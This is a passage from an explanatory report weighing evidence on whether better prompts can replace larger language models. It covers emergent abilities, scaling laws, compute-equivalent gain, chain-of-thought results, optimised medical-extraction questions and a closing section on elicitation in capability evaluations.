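The first tenfold increase raises per-token accuracy by 22 points, more than any later one, but raises the share of fully correct answers by less than 2 points. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. A researcher who had trained only the models at 1×, 10× and 1,000× would see two scores near zero and then a jump to 37%.

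The table also shows why a gain in percentage points is a poor measure of how much scale a prompt can replace. A prompt that halved the loss on the answer's tokens would have the same effect as ten times the compute for every model in the table. It would add less than 2 points to the smallest model's score but 24 points to the score of the model at 1,000×.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but GPT-3 behaved roughly as the calculation predicts. They tested four sizes of the model on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scores jumped as the model got larger when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each of the same answers. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models, which had scored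 zero on a shorter test, got a few right.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. Over 92% of the claims depended on one of two scoring rules. Exact match gives a point only when the whole answer is right. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, so a steady rise in that probability earns no credit until the correct option overtakes the others. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also made ordinary image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

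### What was left of emergence

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because the quality of intermediate reasoning steps also rose suddenly and scores on many multiple-choice tasks jumped.

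The strongest later evidence on their side comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which tracked models' performance during training on two benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The same happened with the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, so the threshold remained even with scores that give partial credit. The paper therefore proposes defining emergence by loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This fits the two-step method well because the same loss threshold can apply to models of any size, but finding the threshold still requires training a model past it.

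*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but climbs steadily on a finer one. The pass-or-fail measure is more useful to someone who needs a correct sum. Counting wrong tokens is a finer measure, but it treats an error in the first digit of a sum the same as an error in the last.

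Prompting may also explain some of the jumps. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute supposed emergent abilities to a mixture of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. The arithmetic and exam results in the first table of jumps all came from few-shot prompts, so part of what larger models gained may have been the ability to use examples.

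The claim that the jumps are unpredictable has held up worst. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out that the original studies often had about five models spread over several orders of magnitude, too few to distinguish a steep but continuous rise from a sudden jump. Using 77 public models, they studied four of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Scores on all four followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin. Steep rises in useful scores are real, but researchers with enough models can often predict them.

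### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Tasks can depart from a simple formula in ways other than steepness. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks that Gadre's team had measured. After they transformed the loss as the error formula requires, scores closely followed a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and then down, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

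That percentage reflects the models as well as the tasks. None of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were ones on which Gadre's team had found little signal in small models. The other results in Lourie and colleagues are harder to explain by model size. Researchers compare models trained on different text by measuring their loss on the same text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4 with the same loss, but when loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do better.

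Small differences in a test can also affect the results. One research team found a clean curve on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, while another found a curve that changed direction. Their tests differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Estimates of how much a prompt helps could also change with the format of the questions.

Lourie and colleagues attributed the problem to current practice and said better methods might overcome it. All three later helped develop one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict scores instead of using a formula. The training data came from 144 training runs, with scores on 66 tasks recorded throughout each. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities the language model assigned to 256,000 tokens of text, the network predicted the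 scores for the rest of the run. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped formula, even though the formula received the true future loss and the network did not. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula.

About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible predictor on each task's own history of scores, and the remaining 10% from the token probabilities. Adding average loss to that history did not improve the predictions. The network also worked on tasks and kinds of model absent from its training data, including models of up to 12 billion parameters when it had trained on none above 1 billion. But it needs data from the first fifth of a training run, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks. It also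 forecasts only how a run in progress will end, whereas a researcher who wants to convert a prompt's benefit into an equivalent amount of compute needs to know what a different model would have scored, often one that nobody has begun to train.

Average loss is an even worse predictor of task performance for models post-trained to reason. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 such models, of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Ranking them by loss on web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their true order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They then had the models read worked solutions to the test problems and recorded 80 statistics, such as how often the next token was among the model's top guesses. A combination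 of these statistics, tuned on other tests, reached 0.81, so how well a model predicts text is still informative if the text resembles the task. In a separate experiment, they used similar statistics from early in a training run to predict later scores, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

### What a given amount of compute can reach

Another approach is to skip loss and measure how well the best models do at each level of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered results for about 7,000 versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They took about 5,000 of the results from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 models themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and most had gone through some post-training.

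Models with the same pre-training compute differ widely in score, because developers post-train them in different ways. So Zhang and colleagues did not fit an average. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models at a given compute fall below, which they call the capability boundary. They left out the top 2% because the data contain many outliers. The boundary has the form

q(z) = y₀ + H·σ(a + βz)

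where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, and σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The score starts at y₀ for very small models and levels off at y₀ + H for very large ones. A more flexible curve fitted the data hardly any better. At 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice Chinchilla's training compute, the boundaries were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
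|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in a mathematics set | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Several steps of reasoning about a story | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models below the earlier curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is easy to pass, because a curve drawn far too high would still be off by only 2 points. But a second measure, which also counts how far scores are from the curve, was stable on the same four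 benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve differed from the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore improves the prediction, but by less than one might expect from the smooth loss curves.

Newer models, however, kept exceeding the old boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Among models released after March 2025, the boundary in mathematics rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a separate curve by parameter count and date. On that curve, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period of the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Both results for mathematics can hold because a model with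 few parameters can still be trained with a lot of compute. At 15 trillion training tokens, a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as Chinchilla.

Some of the rise in mathematics scores could come from models having seen the test problems in training. The team tested this by checking whether models released after the 2025 AIME competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older set would predict. They found no clear sign of this in 90 results, but could not rule out a modest effect.

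They also compared the boundary with the scores of models that had only been pre-trained. These models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training added little there, but they were far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Pre-training appears to supply most of the knowledge a model shows on tests like MMLU-Pro, while its reasoning and instruction-following scores depend heavily on what happens afterwards. Methods that need no further pre-training, including prompts, seem to have more room to improve reasoning than recall.

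The method limits what we can conclude from these curves. They count only pre-training compute, so they leave out the compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning, even when it is large. The boundary describes the models that people have built, so a new training method could raise it at any level of compute, as seems to have happened in mathematics. The leaderboard also tests every model by the same procedure, so its boundaries can't show what a better prompt would add.

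### Curves that include the prompt

To study how a prompt affects scaling, a researcher can fit one curve with it and one without it. Ruan and colleagues did this for chain of thought. Because some model families perform much better than others with the same compute, they compared models using a measure of ability drawn from eight standard benchmarks instead. Scores on these benchmarks are so closely correlated that a single combined number explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers explained about 97%. Within each family, the single combined number rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

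This let them express any model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. They plotted scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against this compute under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained solved examples with only the answers. In the second, it contained eight examples with the reasoning written out. In the third, the model wrote five chains of thought and a program took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The horizontal distance between two curves shows how much more compute would raise scores as much as the change in method does. Davidson's team had already turned this idea into a measure called compute-equivalent gain.

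Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then tested them on 30 models with more. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well both with and without a chain of thought, and did so more reliably than compute or model size alone. Wei's team had listed chain of thought among the methods that suddenly start to work at large sizes, but Ruan and colleagues could forecast its benefit from small models. That benefit increased with ability much more steeply than the benefit of self-consistency did. General knowledge and programming skill mattered more for the scores with a chain of thought than for those without. The value of a chain of thought therefore depended on the model and what it was already good at, so it was not equivalent to a fixed amount of scale. All of these were base models from 2024 or earlier,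 whereas many current models have learned in post-training to reason before they answer.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put compute and the prompt into a single formula:

score = [1 − exp(−A·(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B·(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

C is training compute, n is the length of the prompt in tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each task. Each bracket rises from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns. The penalty cuts the score sharply if the prompt is longer than the model can take in. The researchers fitted this formula to results from 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and different limits on prompt length, using up to 511 solved examples per prompt. The formula's average error was 1.0 percentage point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation.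 The first few examples helped most, and the gains soon levelled off.

This formula assumes the second of the three views, that scale sets the ceiling, because its brackets are multiplied together. The prompt's bracket cannot exceed 1, however long the prompt is, so the score cannot exceed the compute bracket. With the published constants for arithmetic, that limit is about 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16% for the larger one. The formula also implies that adding the same examples multiplies the score by the same factor at every level of compute, so stronger models gain more points. Montgomery and colleagues chose this form because they expected a serious lack of either compute or context to limit the benefit of the other.

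Their data can hardly test that choice, because the models they fitted differ in training compute by a factor of only two, and an additive formula might have done about as well over that range. On five other models, trained with between 2.4 × 10²² and 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most predictions were off by about 7 points or less. But Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 26 points higher on common-sense questions than the formula predicted. Gemma 2 is newer than Llama 2, and the formula does not account for improvements in data or training methods.

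The formula also doesn't account for how a prompt is worded. It treats two relevant 500-token prompts as equal, even if one contains a procedure that solves the problem and the other contains a few loosely related examples. Partly for this reason, *Context Scaling* (2026) classes the formula as a restricted scaling law, which covers the amount of context and its interaction with training compute. According to the paper, the nearest counterparts to the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws for context are still separate curves for particular ways of using it.

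## The case that a better prompt can do the work of a bigger model

If a prompt can replace scale, it should be possible to measure how much scale it replaces. Researchers have estimated this in labelled training examples and in training compute, and some of their figures are very high. By one estimate, including solved examples that spelled out the reasoning helped on a simple spelling task as much as increasing training compute more than 67-fold.

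### What a prompt is worth in training examples

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured how much training data a prompt saves. They fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, on one task at a time in two ways. In the first, they added a new output layer, which had to learn from the examples alone which category each text belonged to. In the second, they turned each problem into a sentence with a blank. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the model read the passage, the words "Based on the previous passage", the question and a blank, which it was trained to fill with "Yes" or "No".

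The researchers trained the versions with and without a prompt on increasing numbers of examples, starting with 10, which took 1,892 runs across all the tasks. This gave two curves of accuracy against number of examples for each task. The horizontal gap between the curves is the number of extra examples the version without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy. The researchers averaged that gap over the range of accuracies that both versions reached.

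| Task | What the model decides | Value of the prompt, in training examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 752 ± 46 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 282 ± 34 |
| CB | Whether one sentence follows from another | 90 ± 2 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −424 ± 74 |

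The prompt hurt performance on WiC, the same word-meaning task on which the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. On other tasks, it saved a lot of work for anyone with only a few hundred labelled examples. It mattered much less to anyone with plenty of data, since even 3,506 examples are under 1% of the 393,000 in MNLI.

Le Scao and Rush also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model had to learn what each name stood for. On MNLI, the prompt was still worth about 3,355 examples, but on the much smaller CB dataset it was worth only 12. With enough data, the model could learn the new answer words and still benefit from the sentence around the blank. The choice between sensible wordings of that sentence usually mattered less than random variation between training runs.

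This experiment used only one model and changed its parameters during training, so it doesn't show that a prompt can replace model size. But a researcher can measure the same horizontal gap on curves of score against training compute, like those Ruan and colleagues drew for chain of thought.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues applied this idea to methods that improve a model after its main training, including prompts. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made without it. The definition has four steps:

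1. Train a model compute-optimally with compute C, and measure its score p without the new method.
2. Measure the score p* of an optimally trained model with the same compute C, this time using the method.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an optimally trained model would need to score p* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with the method outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model had taken 26 times the training compute and still scored lower, the method's gain must be above 26.

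**Few-shot prompting.** The GPT-3 models suit this approach because every size was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The GPT-3 team tested the models on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with up to 32 solved examples in each prompt. With 32 examples, or even one, the 6.7-billion-parameter model outscored the 175-billion-parameter model given none, which is a gain above 26. Davidson and colleagues found a gain of only about 2 on PhysicalQA, which asks about everyday physics, and on CoQA, a conversational test.

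**Chain of thought.** *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested several models, including Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The researchers wrote eight solved problems by hand, with the reasoning spelled out, and used them for nearly all their arithmetic tests without tuning the wording. The comparison prompt contained solved examples with only the final answers. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with a chain of thought outscored the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without one. All three PaLM models trained on 780 billion tokens, so Davidson and colleagues could again use the ratio of sizes as the gain, which was about 9.

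The figure of more than 67 comes from letter concatenation, a task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". With a chain of thought, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM outscored the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without one. On names unlike the examples in the prompt, the results supported only a gain of more than 9. Several mathematics and common-sense tests showed smaller gains.

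The prompt's content seems to have mattered, not just its length. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that when the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before answering, it scored about the same as with the plain prompt. It also scored about the same when it gave its reasoning after the answer. That suggests that the model used the intermediate steps to work out the answer, and that the examples did more than help it draw on relevant knowledge. The method also did not depend on one particular wording. Three people independently wrote reasoning for the same examples, and every version beat the plain prompt by a wide margin.

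Together, these results make a strong case for the first view. A few solved examples, which take very little effort to write, raised scores more than a large increase in training compute did. The effect appeared with two kinds of prompt and with models from two developers. Davidson and colleagues cite an even larger effect in human ratings of how well GPT-3 followed instructions, which a prompt raised more than a 130-fold increase in model size did.

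### Asking better questions about medical records

Early prompts were short and written by hand. Optimisers such as GEPA can now expand a one-line instruction into a detailed guide, and users can rerun them for each new task. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh, 2026) goes further and uses separate questions for each document.

Sharif and colleagues used a language model to pull particular kinds of information out of medical texts. In one example, a patient developed four adverse reactions after starting paroxetine, an antidepressant. With a single general question about adverse reactions, the model found two of them. It found all four when asked several narrower questions, each about a different kind of symptom. Sharif and colleagues call this method List of Questions.

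They wrote the questions with an optimiser called FeedQ. It gives GPT-OSS-120B the document, the kind of information wanted and the correct answers, and the model proposes questions. A separate check rewrites any question that gives an answer away. The model then tries to extract the information using the questions, and FeedQ records what it found, what it missed and what it wrongly added. The model revises its questions using that record, and the loop continues until the score reaches a target or stops improving.

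Sharif and colleagues tested the questions on four datasets with five models. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses correct items or adds wrong ones. The average score was 61.7 with questions based on experts' guidelines and 80.3 with the optimised questions. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 71.1 with the optimised questions, beating Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 69.4 with the guideline-based questions.

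But FeedQ's questions were optimised using the answers. Given four questions about four kinds of symptom that the patient had, the model can infer how many answers to look for and where, even if none of the questions names an answer. Sharif and colleagues describe FeedQ's scores as an upper bound. To get questions for new documents, they trained small models to imitate the optimised questions without seeing the answers. On held-out test data, these models' questions beat the expert questions by only 1.4 points, 62.7 to 61.3.

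The averages over the four datasets show how much of the small model's advantage disappeared:

| Data | Model answering | Expert questions | Machine-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, answers available to the question writer | Qwen3-4B | 57.1 | 71.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 86.2 |
| Test set, answers not available | Qwen3-4B | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 66.1 |

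The machine-written questions in the last two rows come from a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write them. They raised Qwen3-4B's score by 2.7 points, which left it 10 points behind Gemini with expert questions, and they lowered Gemini's score. Because this method needs a second trained model, it is more than a change of prompt.

The expert questions provide better evidence for the first view, because nobody needed to know the answers for any particular document to write them. On the development set, Qwen3-4B scored 57.1 with expert questions, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2 with no questions. A good prompt therefore let a small current model beat one with 30 times as many parameters, although the larger model scored 63.4 when it was given the expert questions too.

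Questions lowered the average score from 54.5 to 46.1 when a model wrote them for each document without special training and without seeing the answers. The model wrote about five questions for each kind of information, which led the answering models to add many wrong items.

### When the larger model gets the same prompt

As in the queens puzzle, the small model wins these comparisons only when the large model doesn't get the good prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that a chain of thought more than doubled the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K. Many of the mistakes the 62-billion-parameter model made with a chain of thought came from misunderstanding the question or leaving out a step, and the larger model fixed a large portion of them with the same prompt.

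Solved examples and chain-of-thought prompts both tended to help larger models more. The largest GPT-3 model made better use of solved examples than the smaller versions did. In the chain-of-thought experiments, models well below 100 billion parameters often wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with the plain prompt. However, PaLM improved at 8 and 62 billion parameters, which shows that the model size needed for chain-of-thought prompting to help depended on the task.

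If a prompt improved models of every size as much as ten times the training compute would, a larger model would still outperform a smaller one when both used it. If the prompt helps larger models more, it widens the gap between them.

Defenders can reply that compute-equivalent gain compares a model with and without a prompt, and expresses the difference as compute. It doesn't imply that a small model would beat a larger one if both had the prompt. Many users also have no choice of model, or need only a certain level of performance. A hospital, for example, may have to keep its records on its own computers and run a model small enough to fit there. If a prompt brings that model up to the required standard, the hospital doesn't need a larger one, even if a larger one might do better.

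The gain also depends on the size of the model used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues note that it could instead be defined as the compute a developer saves by training a smaller model and adding the prompt. The two definitions agree if the prompt's effect is the same at every scale, but otherwise they can give different numbers for the same starting model. Davidson and colleagues therefore decline to extend their figures to larger models.

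### Correcting for models that were not compute-optimal

The definition requires compute-optimal training, but GPT-3 and PaLM were trained before Chinchilla established the optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version was trained on 45. The larger model was therefore weaker than it should have been for 26 times the compute, which made it easier to beat and inflates the gain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their PaLM estimates.

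The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how large this bias is. By that formula, the smaller GPT-3 had a loss of 0.315 above the floor E, and the larger one 0.190. With optimal training, the loss above E falls as C^(−0.178), so going from the first loss to the second takes

(0.315 / 0.190)^(1/0.178) ≈ 17 times the compute

The same calculation for the PaLM models gives:

| Comparison | Tokens per parameter, smaller and larger model | Ratio of actual training compute | Ratio with optimal training |
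|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 and 175 billion (SuperGLUE) | 45 and 1.7 | 26 | 17 |
| PaLM, 62 and 540 billion (GSM8K) | 13 and 1.4 | 9 | 5 |
| PaLM, 8 and 540 billion (letter concatenation) | 98 and 1.4 | 67 | 49 |

These corrections are approximate, because the formula comes from models trained on different text and predicts loss, not test scores. They reduce the gains by a quarter to a half. The gains are still large, so undertraining can't be the whole explanation.

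### Narrow tasks and flat curves

More pre-training usually helps with many tasks at once, but a prompt that explains how to join the last letters of names helps with little else. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a method as useful overall as five times the compute.

How much scale examples can replace depends heavily on the test. The SuperGLUE results suggest that they can replace a 26-fold increase. In the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic tests, however, the largest model with no examples clearly outperformed every smaller model with examples. That model, with 175 billion parameters, took about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, so few-shot prompting on arithmetic replaced less than about a 13-fold increase in training compute.

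Davidson and colleagues' approach favours high figures. When several pairs of models gave different gains on the same benchmark, they kept the highest gain unless they had a specific reason to reject it. They also relied on the papers that introduced each method, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests on which it did well.

A high gain may also mean that scale did little on the task, since matching even a small improvement would then take a lot more compute. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* points out that scores on reasoning tasks with ordinary few-shot prompts often barely improved as models grew. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on mathematics. They fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute. On one test, the line implied that fine-tuning and taking the most common of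 many answers were together worth 1,200,000 times the compute. They called some of these estimates implausibly high.

A defender could say that a flat curve is the best possible argument for prompts, since the prompt raised the score when more training had not. That is a fair point about those models and tasks, but it leaves no exchange rate between prompts and compute. If more compute doesn't raise the score, no amount of it is equivalent to the prompt. Defenders can answer the charge of narrowness more convincingly, because most users want a model for particular tasks and can write a new prompt for each one. Chain of thought also helped with several kinds of problem, so it is less narrow than most prompts.

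### How relative gains favour weak models

Xu and colleagues tried to convert a prompt's benefit into model size. In their test of placing the last queen on a chessboard, a structured prompt raised the average score of seven models from 37.4% to 90.0%. They estimated that a model using the plain prompt would need about 102 billion parameters to match the score that Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion, got with the structured prompt. That is about 8.5 times Gemma 3's actual size.

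Their own results don't fit that figure. Gemma scored 88.2% with the structured prompt, while the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored only 57.8% with the plain one. If scores rise with size, matching Gemma's score with the plain prompt would take more than 120 billion parameters, so the ratio must be above 10, though it's unclear by how much. Xu and colleagues estimated that each doubling in size added 7.8 points with the plain prompt. At that rate, getting from 57.8% to 88.2% would take almost four more doublings, or nearly 1.8 trillion parameters, about 150 times Gemma's size. That is far larger than any model they tested, and implausible for a puzzle whose answer is always the one empty column.

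Xu and colleagues also conclude that smaller models benefit disproportionately. That depends on how one measures the benefit:

| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Relative gain | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 83.8% | 245% | 59.5 | 79% |
| Gemma3-12B | 30.5% | 88.2% | 189% | 57.7 | 83% |
| Gemma3-27B | 37.2% | 89.5% | 141% | 52.3 | 83% |
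| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 96.4% | 67% | 38.6 | 91% |

The relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score, so a low starting score makes it look large. GPT-OSS-120B could not have achieved Qwen's 245%, because a perfect score would have been a gain of only 73%. The largest model benefited most when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. Qwen3-8B made 1.8 times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B with the plain prompt and 4.5 times as many with the structured prompt.

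The two Gemma models are the best evidence for the defenders because they belong to the same family. The 27-billion-parameter model led the 12-billion one by 6.7 points with the plain prompt but by only 1.3 with the structured one. For someone who can accept about 1 more error in 100 answers, the smaller model would be good enough. But both scores with the structured prompt were near 90%, which left less room for a gap, and a harder task might have widened it again.

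### Smaller gains on newer models

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought using results from newer models that they expected to be less undertrained than PaLM. The results covered eight tests and two models, with 52 and 175 billion parameters. For each test, they drew a line through the two models' scores without chain of thought and used it to estimate how large a model without chain of thought would need to be to match the smaller model with it.

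On seven of the eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2, including 1.2 on MMLU's exam questions, 1.3 on LogiQA's logical reasoning questions and 2 on HellaSwag's passage continuations. The eighth test was AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Without a chain of thought, the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one, so the line sloped downwards and gave a gain of 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues dismissed as meaningless.

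These figures are far below 9 and 67, but they don't show that the earlier gains disappeared. Apart from AQuA, the tests involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation than those on which PaLM gained most. On AQuA, a chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, a substantial benefit that the calculation could not capture. None of the eight tests was among those that produced the high PaLM figures, so the drop could come from the better-trained models, the different questions or both. A line through two points is also weak evidence, and this one assumes that both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

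Even a small gain can be worth a lot of money. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that price, a prompt with a gain of 1.5 would improve performance as much as another $25 million of training compute, though a developer with many users could lose the saving to the higher cost of each query.

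## The case that scale sets the ceiling and prompts only bring it out

In most of the comparisons where a small model with a good prompt beat a large one, the large model did better still once it had the same prompt. People who put scale first would expect this. In their view, training determines the best score a model could get on a task, and the prompt determines how close the model comes to it. In Lesort and colleagues' notation, where θ stands for the parameters and p for the prompt, the ceiling is the highest score that any p can produce while θ stays fixed. (Zhang and colleagues' capability boundaries estimate something similar from training compute, but only with standard prompts.)

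### The bitter lesson

This view draws on an older argument about AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published a year before GPT-3, concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, building in knowledge always helps at first, but the gains level off and the approach can even hold back progress. Methods that scale up search and learning eventually overtake it.

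Sutton's argument extends easily to prompts, though he doesn't discuss them. A prompt that tells a model how to check each column of a chessboard is human knowledge built into the system. If the pattern holds, the prompt will help today's models but stop mattering once later models learn during training to do the checking unprompted.

However, the bitter lesson is an argument against hand-written procedures more than against prompts as such. Sutton objected partly because encoding knowledge takes time away from work on general methods, but most prompts take only minutes to write. Automatic prompt optimisation is also a kind of search, and Sutton names search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation.

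### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) made a similar case about GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they only need to train larger and larger versions for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

In Branwen's explanation, a network can predict some of the sums in its training text by memorising them, which works well early in training. But web text contains too many sums to memorise, so a large enough network trained for long enough does better by learning a general procedure for addition. Likewise, web text is full of small tasks that differ slightly from one another, and a large network predicts them best by learning how to pick up a task from the text it is given. If this is right, the ability to use a prompt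 is a product of scale.

The essay also explains how a tiny improvement in loss can reflect a whole new ability. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that can't match pronouns to names has to guess between "he" and "she". That fifty-fifty guess adds one bit to its loss, which is less than 0.02 bits per character when spread over the sentence's 73 characters, yet any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Subtler abilities, such as following a plot in which several people deceive each other, would change the average even less. The last reductions in loss take the most compute, and they may bring the abilities people want most. Branwen admitted not knowing which abilities a given reduction would bring, and knew of nobody else who did.

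Branwen also thought that bad prompts had lowered some of GPT-3's benchmark scores, and wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model that fails a problem may be able to solve it with a better prompt, so any measured score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

According to Branwen, GPT-3's arithmetic improved enormously when people wrote long numbers with commas, which change how a number is split into tokens but give no information about how to add. Branwen also reported that better prompts took GPT-3 above 70% on the word-meaning test where it had originally done no better than chance. Google's PaLM had needed about eight times GPT-3's training compute to score well above chance on that test. These results can be interpreted as showing that better prompts replaced a lot of extra training, or that GPT-3 already had the ability.

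### Elicitation

Branwen's warning matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a bad prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts careful prompts and access to tools as elicitation, meaning ways to find out what a model can be used to do. The term can also cover extra computation. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate...*, in The Decoder, describes a study in which larger computing budgets raised agents' success rates by up to 25 percent. An improvement that evaluators call elicitation may therefore come from extra compute at run time, as the third view holds.

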